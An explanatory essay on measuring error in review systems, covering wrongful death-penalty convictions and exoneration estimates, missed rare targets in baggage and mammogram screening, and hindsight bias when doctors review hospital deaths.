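The number is more plausible than it looks. It comes from applying the death row rate to about 8 million prison sentences, which implies that roughly 1.1% of them were wrong. Nobody knows enough about ordinary convictions to rule that out. In Virginia, officials found old rape files containing biological evidence from before the state's laboratory used DNA tests. Two of the 22 cases in a preliminary batch, or 9%, turned out to be wrongful convictions, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 21%.

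### What happens when a prisoner leaves death row

Most prisoners who receive a death sentence eventually leave death row alive, usually with a life sentence. Because their trials are already over, leaving death row changes how closely their cases are checked but not the chance that the jury convicted an innocent person. This makes it possible to see the effect of checking separately.

Gross and colleagues followed all 7,482 people whom US courts sentenced to death from January 1973 to December 2004. Their status at the end of 2004 was as follows:

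| Status | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Off death row but not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died of suicide or natural causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

In 107 of the 117 exonerations, the successful legal proceedings began while the prisoner was still under threat of execution, even though more than a third of all the prisoners studied had moved to ordinary prison sentences. After adjusting for time spent in each situation, Gross and colleagues estimated that prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who did. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one-sixteenth to one-quarter.

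The search drops off because lawyers are more likely to pursue a plausible claim of innocence if their client may be executed, and judges and governors are more likely to accept one. Walter McMillian spent six years on death row in Alabama after police pressured a witness into accusing him of murder. His lawyer said McMillian got adequate representation only because he had been sentenced to death.

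This is the best available evidence of uneven checking. The prisoners who leave death row are not a random sample, but Gross and colleagues think they are more likely to be innocent than those who stay, because judges who doubt a prisoner's guilt are more willing to overturn a death sentence. If so, the eightfold drop understates the effect of checking.

A factor of eight is still far short of 130. But former death row prisoners had full trials and years of appeals, so their cases left much better records than those of people who pleaded guilty to burglary. Closer checking could therefore explain much more of the disproportion than a factor of eight, but the data do not show how much.

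### How the 4.1% estimate works

Only 1.6% of the prisoners had been exonerated, but that figure underestimates wrongful convictions. Many had arrived on death row recently, and exoneration takes about ten years on average. Others had left death row before anyone finished investigating their cases. Gross and colleagues therefore asked what share would eventually be exonerated if every prisoner remained under threat of execution.

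The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early. Medical studies usually measure the time until death. This study measured the time until exoneration, so "survival" here means remaining on death row. At each point after conviction, the method counts only the people still on death row and calculates what share of them are exonerated next. It then combines those shares over time.

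In a simplified example, 1,000 people receive death sentences. Courts clear ten of them in the first decade, or 1%. At the end of that decade another 590 leave for other reasons, so 400 remain. Courts clear eight of those in the second decade, or 2%. A simple count gives 18 exonerations among 1,000 people, or 1.8%. The survival method multiplies the chance of not being cleared in each decade, 0.99 × 0.98, to get about 0.97, so the estimated share exonerated is about 3%. The method treats the 590 people who left as if they would have been cleared at the same rate as those who stayed.

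With the real data, the estimate reaches 4.1% at 21.4 years after conviction, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. It falls to 2.2% if we assume that the executed and resentenced prisoners had no chance of later exoneration. Nearly half of the 4.1% therefore depends on an assumption about what would have happened to people who left death row.

It therefore matters which prisoners left death row. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent than those who stayed, because checking becomes more careful as an execution approaches. Resentenced prisoners were probably more likely to be innocent. Gross and O'Brien describe a former Supreme Court clerk who feared that a prisoner facing execution was innocent. The clerk and a colleague found an unrelated legal ground for sending the case back to a lower court, and the Court followed their recommendation. The official record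 would not list doubts about guilt as a reason for the decision.

Gross and colleagues tested the effect of these two biases. Assuming that no executed prisoner would ever have been exonerated and that resentenced prisoners had twice the average chance, they got an estimate of 4.4%. The estimate would still be 4.1% if resentenced prisoners had only 1.77 times the average chance. If they had exactly the average chance, the same formula gives about 3.3%. The claim that 4.1% is conservative therefore depends partly on a plausible but untested assumption about why courts remove people from death row.

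Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If 10% of the exonerated prisoners were really guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%, and if 20% were guilty it would fall to 3.3%. But Gross and colleagues also assume that every innocent person who stays on death row for 21.4 years is exonerated. In fact, 216 prisoners had stayed longer than that, and some of them may have been innocent. Gross and colleagues think this second error is larger than the first, which is another reason they call their estimate conservative.

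Earlier estimates were lower mainly because they made less allowance for undiscovered errors. Gross and O'Brien counted 86 exonerations by the end of 2004 among 3,792 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 1989. By then, nearly all the exonerations in that group had probably happened. Their estimate was 2.3%, with a confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.9%, but it counted as guilty any innocent people who had been moved to life sentences and forgotten. Gross and O'Brien also cite the law professor Michael Risinger, who estimated an error rate of at least 3.3% in death sentences for murders that included rape, based on only 11 DNA exonerations.

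All these figures are far above the 0.027% that Scalia quoted for all felony convictions. They do not show that capital trials are less accurate than other trials, because nobody has a comparable estimate for any other crime. Gross and colleagues say that no data confirm or refute their belief that murder cases produce more wrongful convictions. If closer checking explained the whole difference, about 4% of ordinary prison sentences would also have to be wrong, or roughly 330,000 sentences between 1977 and 2004.

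The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence and the Death Penalty* (2026) counts 203 people exonerated from death row since 1973. Only about 17% of these cases have DNA evidence, while 70.5% involve official misconduct. People exonerated in 2024 had waited a record average of 38.7 years. Exonerations this late fall well outside the 21.4 years that the 4.1% estimate covers, which supports the view that the estimate is too low.

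The National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 3,797 exonerations across all crimes since 1989 when *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* cited it, and 36.7% of them were for murder. Even exoneration lists are checked unevenly. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Innocence Epidemic*, the centre had expanded its list from 43 names to 174 without systematically reviewing old cases for exonerations it had missed.

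### Death sentences that appeal courts overturn

Appeal courts reverse far more death sentences than one would expect from the number of exonerations. *A Broken System*, a Columbia University project that Liebman (2002) described in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, covered every death sentence from 1973 to 1995. State courts threw out 47% of the sentences they reviewed because of serious legal error. Federal courts then found serious error in 40% of those that remained, for an overall error rate of 68%.

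The Columbia researchers did not get the 68% by following every sentence to the end. West, Fagan and Liebman (2001), in *Look Who's Extrapolating*, set out the calculation:

| Stage of review | Sentences reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| State direct appeal | 4,578 | 1,885 | 41% |
| Later state review | 2,693 | 255 | about 10% |
| Federal review | 599 | 237 | 40% |

Of every 100 death sentences, 41 are overturned at the first stage of review, six at the second and 21 at the third, which leaves 32. This estimate uses a method similar to the survival analysis of exonerations. It applies the reversal rate at each stage to all the cases that could reach that stage, including 1,839 still waiting for federal review.

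Latzer and Cauthen (2001), in *Another Recount*, objected that the rate should be calculated from all the cases available for review, not just those that courts had reviewed at each stage, which would make it 52%. Dividing all 2,377 reversals by the 4,578 sentences that had at least one review gives the same figure. The law professor Joseph Hoffmann used all 5,760 death sentences in the period, including those still awaiting their first review, and got about 40%. West and colleagues replied that his method treats every unfinished review as if the court had upheld the sentence.

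About 40% of the sentences had already been overturned, and 68% is a reasonable forecast of the share that eventually would be if the unfinished cases resembled the finished ones. That forecast could be too high or too low, because only about a quarter of the cases eligible for federal review had received it. Even by the lowest figure, courts found serious legal errors in a large share of capital cases.

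However, a legal error does not mean that the defendant was innocent. Incompetent defence lawyers, suppressed evidence, misleading jury instructions and biased judges or jurors caused about three-quarters of the reversals at the two later stages. Half of the reversals at those stages affected the finding of guilt as well as the sentence, and the rest affected only the sentence. When courts retried cases that later state review had overturned, 82% ended in a sentence less severe than death. The first Columbia report found that 7% ended in acquittal, and the second found 9%.

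Latzer and Cauthen complained that combining reversed convictions with reversed sentences makes the system look worse than it is. Fagan, Liebman and West (2000), in *Death is the Whole Ball Game*, replied that a capital case has failed in its main purpose if the death sentence does not stand. Both points are reasonable, because a guilty person wrongly sentenced to death is a false alarm about who qualifies for execution but not about who committed the murder.

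Hoffmann suspected that many reversals at the first stage were for technicalities. The Columbia researchers had no data on the reasons for those reversals, which made up most of all reversals. West and colleagues answered that elected state judges have little incentive to overturn death sentences for trivial reasons, and that courts already ignore errors they consider harmless. These arguments make Hoffmann's suspicion less plausible, but they don't show why the courts reversed those cases.

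The most serious errors can also go unreversed. Liebman described four innocent men whose death sentences survived every stage of review. In one of the best-known failures, Illinois courts called the evidence against Anthony Porter overwhelming before journalism students helped establish his innocence. A court can overturn a guilty person's sentence because of an unfair trial and uphold the conviction of an innocent person whose trial looked fair.

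For the same reason, a reversal rate of 68% does not mean that 68% of executed prisoners were wrongly executed. Latzer and Cauthen attributed this inference to the Columbia researchers and pointed out that it assumes reversed and upheld cases are alike, when the purpose of review is to separate them. Gross and colleagues also expect a lower share of innocent people among the executed than among everyone sentenced to death. If 4.1% of executed prisoners had been innocent, more than 50 innocent people would have been executed in 35 years. They do not believe that happened, but they are almost certain that several were.

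Comparisons within the death penalty system provide the project's most useful evidence on whether capital cases are judged worse. Places that imposed more death sentences per homicide had higher reversal rates. Among counties with at least 600 homicides and five death sentences, the ten that used the penalty most had an average reversal rate of 71% at the first and last stages of review, compared with 41% for the ten that used it least. The first group sent 16 people to death row who were later found not guilty, and the second group sent none. Some of that gap would arise simply because the first group sentenced more people to death, but that would not explain its higher reversal rate.

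Uneven checking explains this pattern less well, because all death sentences get intensive review. The pattern fits Gross's argument that officials who pursue more cases take on weaker ones. It could also reflect poorly funded courts or judges under political pressure, both of which Liebman linked to higher reversal rates.

At the federal stage, reversal was less likely when the murder involved more aggravating factors. This could mean that Gross is wrong to expect more wrongful convictions for the most horrifying murders, but there are two other possible explanations. An extra aggravating factor makes a death sentence easier to justify, whether or not the police arrested the right person. Judges may also be less willing to overturn the sentence for an especially brutal killing. Choosing between these explanations would require data that separated errors about guilt from errors about punishment.

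### Guilty people who go free

When a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the actual offender usually remains free. Gross and O'Brien note that this defeats the purposes of punishment, because the state cannot deter or lock up someone it is not looking for. When errors are counted by crime, one wrongful conviction can therefore be both a false alarm and a missed case. Convictions for crimes that never happened are an exception. In Los Angeles, Dallas and Tulia, Texas, police lied about drug or gun offences, and at least 135 innocent people were later exonerated.

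Most missed cases do not involve a wrongful conviction, and they are even harder to count. In 1995, police cleared 65% of known murders, usually by arresting someone, compared with 45% of serious violent crimes overall. The extra effort put into murder cases therefore probably catches more guilty people. But an arrest does not prove that police found the killer. Some guilty suspects also avoid charges or win acquittal, and nobody spends years reinvestigating acquittals to identify them.

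Without those numbers, researchers cannot calculate a detection rate or d′ for murder investigations, so they cannot determine whether wrongful convictions come from a lower threshold or from a poorer ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

The most informative study would compare similar murders in which prosecutors did and did not seek the death penalty, and check the convictions in both groups equally thoroughly. Comparing people sentenced to death with those sentenced to life would be misleading, because interviews with capital jurors suggest that lingering doubt about guilt is the best predictor of a life sentence. Gross and colleagues conclude that innocent people are more common among convicted capital defendants who are not sentenced to death than among those who are.

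Gross and O'Brien rule out a true experiment because researchers cannot ethically assign criminal investigations to different methods. The Virginia rape files suggest a more practical approach. The state seems to have kept the samples for reasons unrelated to doubts about guilt, so testing them all can reveal errors that no lawyer was looking for. Researchers could test stored samples from murders that included rape, comparing cases where prosecutors sought the death penalty with cases from places where the law did not allow it. They would need to match the cases on the original evidence, the relationship between killer and victim, and the amount of publicity.

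If the wrongful conviction rate were higher in murder cases where prosecutors sought death than in those where they didn't, the death penalty would probably be making judgement worse. If the rate were the same in both groups but well above the rate for comparable rapes in which the victim survived, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of murder cases or the pressure to solve them. If all three rates were similar, closer checking would explain most of the disproportion in this group of crimes. Testing samples from unsolved cases and acquittals as well would begin to show how many guilty people each system misses.

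## Do experts miss serious cases because they are rare?

Researchers can hide a known number of weapons in luggage images, or tumours in a set of mammograms, and count every miss, whereas nobody can count the guilty people whom murder investigations miss. Researchers can also make the targets rarer without making them harder to see. If people then miss a larger share, the cause must be how they search or decide.

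In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed volunteers cluttered images somewhat like those on an airport X-ray screen. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They raised almost no false alarms (about 0.03%), so the experiment could not show whether they had become more reluctant to report a target or worse at recognising one.

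### Stricter thresholds and shorter searches

People might miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before calling anything a target, which is consistent with the formula for the best threshold, since it gives a higher threshold when real cases are scarce. They might also stop looking sooner because, after a long run of empty images, they expect the next one to be empty too.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people require about each object they examine and how long they search before giving up. In a simulated baggage search, they put targets in 98% of the images. People took much longer than usual to say "absent" and raised more false alarms, but they didn't say "present" any faster, as they would have if they simply rushed whichever answer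 they gave most often. In a second experiment, the share of images with targets rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The threshold for saying "present" changed with it, and so did the time people took to say "absent", while their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) and the time they took to find a target stayed about the same.

A colleague can ask a reviewer with a strict threshold to reconsider evidence of a failure that they dismissed, but a reviewer who stopped early never saw that evidence. Stopping early can also lower a reviewer's d′ even if they judge what they read as well as before. Suppose a reviewer who reads whole files finds 90% of failures and raises alarms on 10% of harmless cases, which gives a d′ of 2.6. If they read only half of each file, and the evidence is equally likely to be in either half, they find about 45% of failures and raise alarms on about 5%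 of harmless cases, and their d′ falls to 1.5.

If shorter searches caused most of the misses, d′ should drop when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable drop. The average drop was 0.13 standard deviations, and anything from a slight improvement to a drop of 0.37 would fit the data. The threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. This estimate is probably somewhat exaggerated, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

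Eye tracking suggests that a larger share of misses occur because people never look at the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. But showing people which parts of an image they had not yet examined does not seem to help. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it neither made searches more thorough nor reduced the prevalence effect.

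Their own experiments suggest that rarity also affects where people look. They asked 102 students to search for a T among Ls in displays, 10% of which contained a T. When they added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, without a significant rise in false alarms. The students also took about 3.0 seconds to say "absent", up from 2.8, which could mean they were searching for longer. But Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements in a later experiment and found that the extra displays did not change the number of objects people inspected or their threshold. Instead, people looked more readily at objects that shared features with the target.

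People miss rare targets even when they don't have to decide when to stop searching. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who watched a moving display continuously, and attributed the misses to a higher activation threshold, meaning that an object has to look more like the target before it attracts attention.

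### Slips of response

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected a simpler cause, that people who have pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times may press it again out of habit just before they notice the target. The researchers asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes and other objects, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

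| Images containing a tool | Tools missed without the correction key | Tools missed with the correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first group. People without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. After missing a rare tool, they took 161 milliseconds longer to answer the next image than the image before it, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

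Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. But each group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% may have been real, and a rise of that size would matter in a hospital. The conclusion also fails for harder searches. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed more weapons when weapons were rare, even though they could correct their answers. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, made people wait before answering. The delay removed the prevalence effect when a single simple feature set the target apart, but not when people had to find a T among Ls.

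Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain missed cancers. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, whereas the volunteers judged 1,400 images, each in under three seconds. They also doubted that rarity affects radiologists much, citing a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which it had no significant effect on accuracy. That study measured accuracy across all possible thresholds, so it would not have detected a change in threshold alone. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence as they would if the threshold had moved.

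### Mammograms slipped into routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under invented names to the screening queue of a large urban hospital, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the other women had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising any of the added cases. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

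Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, which took about three hours. These mammograms were an enriched set, a batch in which serious cases are more common than in ordinary work.

| | Routine screening | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

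Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in misses, but it could plausibly explain the difference in false alarms. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine screening. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were possible to see.

The radiologists read the same mammograms in both settings, so the selection of hard cases cannot explain the result. But the settings differed in more than the base rate. A false alarm in the laboratory did not send a healthy woman for more tests, so the radiologists may have flagged doubtful images more freely there. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced misses. This is a good argument against the suggestion that they were careless at work, but it does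 not rule out a different attitude to false alarms.

The formulas give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of 0.16 for the routine results, and a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of −0.28 for the enriched results. With so few cases, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. The threshold moved by about 0.4. It would have moved by about 3 if the radiologists had adjusted perfectly to the base rate and weighed the two errors the same way in both settings. Either they adjusted only partly, or they considered a missed cancer much worse when they believed the patient was real.

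*Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a first-person account of the study in Scientific American, warns that the 30% is not the hospital's overall miss rate, because the researchers specially chose the cases. It suggests that roughly half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because they are rare. This is a rough extrapolation, since the laboratory readings differed from clinical work in other ways.

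Researchers disagree about how much expertise protects people from missing rare cases. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity moved their thresholds. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% and people learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal, but the professionals shifted less. Even professionals who looked at more than 1,000 blood samples a year shifted significantly.

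### Extremely rare and especially serious targets

Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than many serious failures occur. Data on rarer targets come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Thirty of those items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When they did appear, players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

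These figures come from *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014), which found that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency reduced detection by about the same number of percentage points. But Mitroff and Biggs compared different items, whereas Evans and colleagues used the same mammograms at both base rates. Some rare items may have been harder to see, and players had less practice recognising them. The players were also not professional screeners.

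Even so, the game shows how an overall base rate can hide much rarer forms of the target. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Reviewers looking for cancer may almost never see that sign, and an enriched batch may not help them if it contains only familiar ones. In another of the 2026 experiments by Becker and colleagues, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared more often in those displays.

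Experts seem to find serious targets more readily than minor ones. Nakashima, Watanabe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of expert knowledge on medical search*, asked radiologists to look for lesions that varied in seriousness and frequency. The radiologists were better at detecting the serious ones, and an experiment with novices ruled out the possibility that those were simply easier to see. Nakashima and colleagues think radiologists acquire a specialised ability to detect the lesions that matter in practice. But the radiologists still detected fewer lesions when lesions were rare, so knowing that a failure is serious does not remove the effect of rarity.

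### When rarity produces more false alarms

In some experiments, people have responded to rarity in the opposite way, by widening what they count as a target. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people judged neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

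In what Levari and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change, people lower their threshold for calling something a target as targets become rare. This is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect, in which people raise their threshold.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that both effects can occur in the same task. People judged coloured dots, and the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and less strict when they were not. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) stayed about the same in both conditions.

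Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track different information depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people notice only that they are saying "blue" less often than before. They may suspect that they are missing some blue dots and start calling doubtful ones blue. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and they become stricter to avoid them.

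*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the comparison to visual search. People looked for a T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them and gave up sooner. The 98 people who received no feedback did not miss significantly more, but they raised more false alarms.

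The loosening is less consistent than the tightening, especially among experts. Without feedback, neither the professionals nor the novices who judged blood cells changed their threshold significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that, in a large online study of skin lesions, people without feedback became only slightly less strict, and this could have been chance. People may loosen their standards more easily for categories without a clear boundary, such as the colour blue or unethical research, than for a distinct object such as a gun.

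Experts rarely get feedback on each case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that human screeners would be unnecessary if the right answer were always known. But experts can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Radiologists know from training and experience that few screening mammograms show cancer, which could explain why they missed more of the planted cancers in routine work. The blood cell professionals who began without feedback were also strict about calling cells abnormal from the start, even though half the cells were. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the professionals may have brought this caution from their jobs.

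Caruso and colleagues estimate that feedback after every answer increases the shift towards strictness by about one standard deviation. Experiments that provide it may therefore exaggerate how many rare failures experts miss at work. The opposite risk, false alarms, is greatest for people who judge a vague category, do not know how common real cases are and rarely learn whether they were right. A panel judging whether a professional was negligent may be in that position, although these experiments did not test such panels.

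### Why results from an enriched review do not carry over

An institution that gives reviewers a batch full of serious failures should expect them to miss fewer failures and raise more false alarms than in ordinary work. If it uses the results to predict their everyday performance, the prediction will be wrong. The table applies the rates measured by Evans and colleagues to 10,000 routine mammograms, of which 100 show cancer.

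| | Enriched set of 100 | 10,000 routine cases, predicted from the enriched set | 10,000 routine cases, at the rates measured in routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 44 of 50 | 88 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 14 of 50 | about 2,670 of 9,900 | 1,980 of 9,900 |
| Yield | 77% | 3% | 3% |

The prediction understates missed cancers by more than half and overstates false alarms by about a third. In either case, yield drops from 77% to 3% because healthy women make up nearly all of the routine queue. The figures would differ for a typical mix of mammograms, but an institution that reported only the first column would give a far too favourable picture.

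Real review batches also differ from this one because an earlier screen has usually removed the obvious cases. The higher base rate should reduce misses, but the greater difficulty should increase both misses and false alarms. If the two effects on misses cancel out, reviewers may appear to find the usual share of failures, even though they are applying a lower threshold to harder cases.

A change in threshold can also last beyond the batch that caused it. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement continued into the fifth, where weapons were rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that,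 in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms. It is unclear how long such a change would last in a working week.

### A field test

Evans and colleagues suggest comparing known cases planted in routine screening with known cases planted at the next stage, where women return for further examination and cancer is much more common. At both stages, unlike in a laboratory session, radiologists would believe that their decisions affected patients. Researchers could assign the planted cases to either stage at random and give the radiologists the same images, time and information at both. They could also vary the share of planted cancers at the second stage, for example from 5% in some months to 20% in others, to separate the effect of the base rate from other differences between the stages.

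The main practical obstacle is the number of cases needed. Researchers would need about 290 real cancers at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20%. Planting that many in routine screening would take more than four years at the pace of the original experiment.

Airports could run a similar test much faster. Many countries already require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether screeners notice them. Researchers could randomly assign a different rate of inserted weapons to each checkpoint and measure how detection changed. They would also need bags they knew were harmless to count false alarms. If d′ stayed the same while misses fell and false alarms rose at checkpoints with more inserted weapons, researchers could directly estimate how far the higher rate shifted professional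 screeners' thresholds.

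## Does knowing the outcome distort medical case reviews?

Doctors who review a hospital death already know that the patient died, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners decide before anyone knows the outcome. The reviewers must judge whether colleagues who did not know the patient would die acted reasonably. Hindsight bias could make sensible care look negligent, which would be a false alarm.

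### How doctors review a death

*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how a university hospital in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, reviews patient deaths. Experienced nurses read the records of every patient who dies there and look for triggers, which are clues that care may have caused harm. Any record with a trigger goes to a committee of specialists. The specialist in the closest field studies the case and presents it at a weekly meeting. After consulting the doctors who treated the patient, the committee decides whether care harmed the patient, whether the harm was potentially preventable and whether it contributed to the death.

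"Preventable" has no agreed definition. The Maastricht committee calls a harm preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it. Reviewers using that definition can easily rely on hindsight, because a sensible doctor might not have taken those measures at the time. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) used a different test at a hospital in Ottawa, described in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*. They asked reviewers how likely the patient would have been to leave hospital alive if staff had given the care that their peers would agree was standard.

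In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) analysed reviews that used two further versions. British reviewers judged whether a death was preventable "on the balance of probability", meaning a chance above 50%. American reviewers estimated the chance of preventing it "if care had been optimal". Optimal care is a higher standard than care that peers would accept, so a death could count as preventable in one study and not in another without any reviewer making a mistake.

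### Identical care with different outcomes

Researchers can measure the effect of knowing the outcome by describing the same care to two groups of doctors and changing only what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) did this in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, using 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured someone. For each case, they wrote a matching version that changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or a permanent injury to a temporary one. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care. The anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to call it substandard when the injury was permanent.

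Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, asked 93 British clinicians to score three short cases for an imaginary review meeting. Each clinician learned, at random, that the patient had either recovered fully or died shortly after going home. When the patient recovered, clinicians scored the care as good in a case of a swollen leg and adequate in a case of headache. When the patient died, they scored both as poor. The outcome made no clear difference in a case of chest pain. Senior doctors were as biased as junior ones. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a review on the medical blog St Emlyn’s, points out that the survey was small and came from a single centre, and that every case received scores ranging from very poor to excellent, so the outcome was far from the only source of disagreement.

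Neither experiment shows which outcome distorts judgement more, because every reviewer knew an outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, included a group that was not told any outcome. They asked 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners to judge four cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. The outcome had no significant effect on ratings of the excellent care, for a headache. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care adequate in the other three cases.

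| Case | Quality of care, set in advance | Patient did badly | No outcome given | Patient did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The table shows both kinds of error. When doctors weren't told the outcome, 16% criticised the good care for abdominal pain, compared with 56% when they knew the patient had done badly. For chest pain, 8% found the poor care adequate when they weren't told the outcome, compared with 24% when they knew the patient had done well. Knowing about a bad outcome also led more doctors to criticise the below-average care for the injured patient, so it wasn't always misleading.

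If the abdominal pain case represents harmless cases and the chest pain case represents real failures, the formulas give a d′ of about 2.4 for doctors who weren't told the outcome. If half the doctors are instead told of a good outcome and half of a bad one, regardless of the quality of care, their combined detection rate is about 86% and their false alarm rate 34%, so d′ falls to about 1.5. Using the injury case as the real failure gives a smaller drop, from 1.5 to 1.1. These are rough figures from two or three cases, but they show how much accuracy a review could lose if knowing the outcome shifts the threshold.

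In practice the loss should be smaller, because poor care leads to bad outcomes more often than good care does. A death is therefore some evidence that something went wrong, particularly if the records are incomplete. But this doesn't fully excuse the reviewers. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people judged medical decisions and gambles after learning the results. They rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Those the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count.

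The Dutch doctors also misjudged how predictable the outcomes were. On average, those who did not know what happened to the patient with abdominal pain put the chance of a bad outcome at 15%, while those who knew the outcome was bad put it at 32%. One bad outcome is weak evidence about how often such patients do badly, so it can hardly justify doubling the estimate.

Telling reviewers to concentrate on how colleagues reached a decision may not stop the outcome from influencing them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam to mark invented cases in which the trainee had overlooked a possible diagnosis. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version and got worse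 because of a clot in the other. Across all the cases, the average mark was 6.3 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.3 when the patient did badly. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same oversight passed or failed depending on what happened to the patient. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning and actions, and hardly any were about the result, so the supervisors probably believed they were already judging the process.

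### Mistakes that nobody reviews

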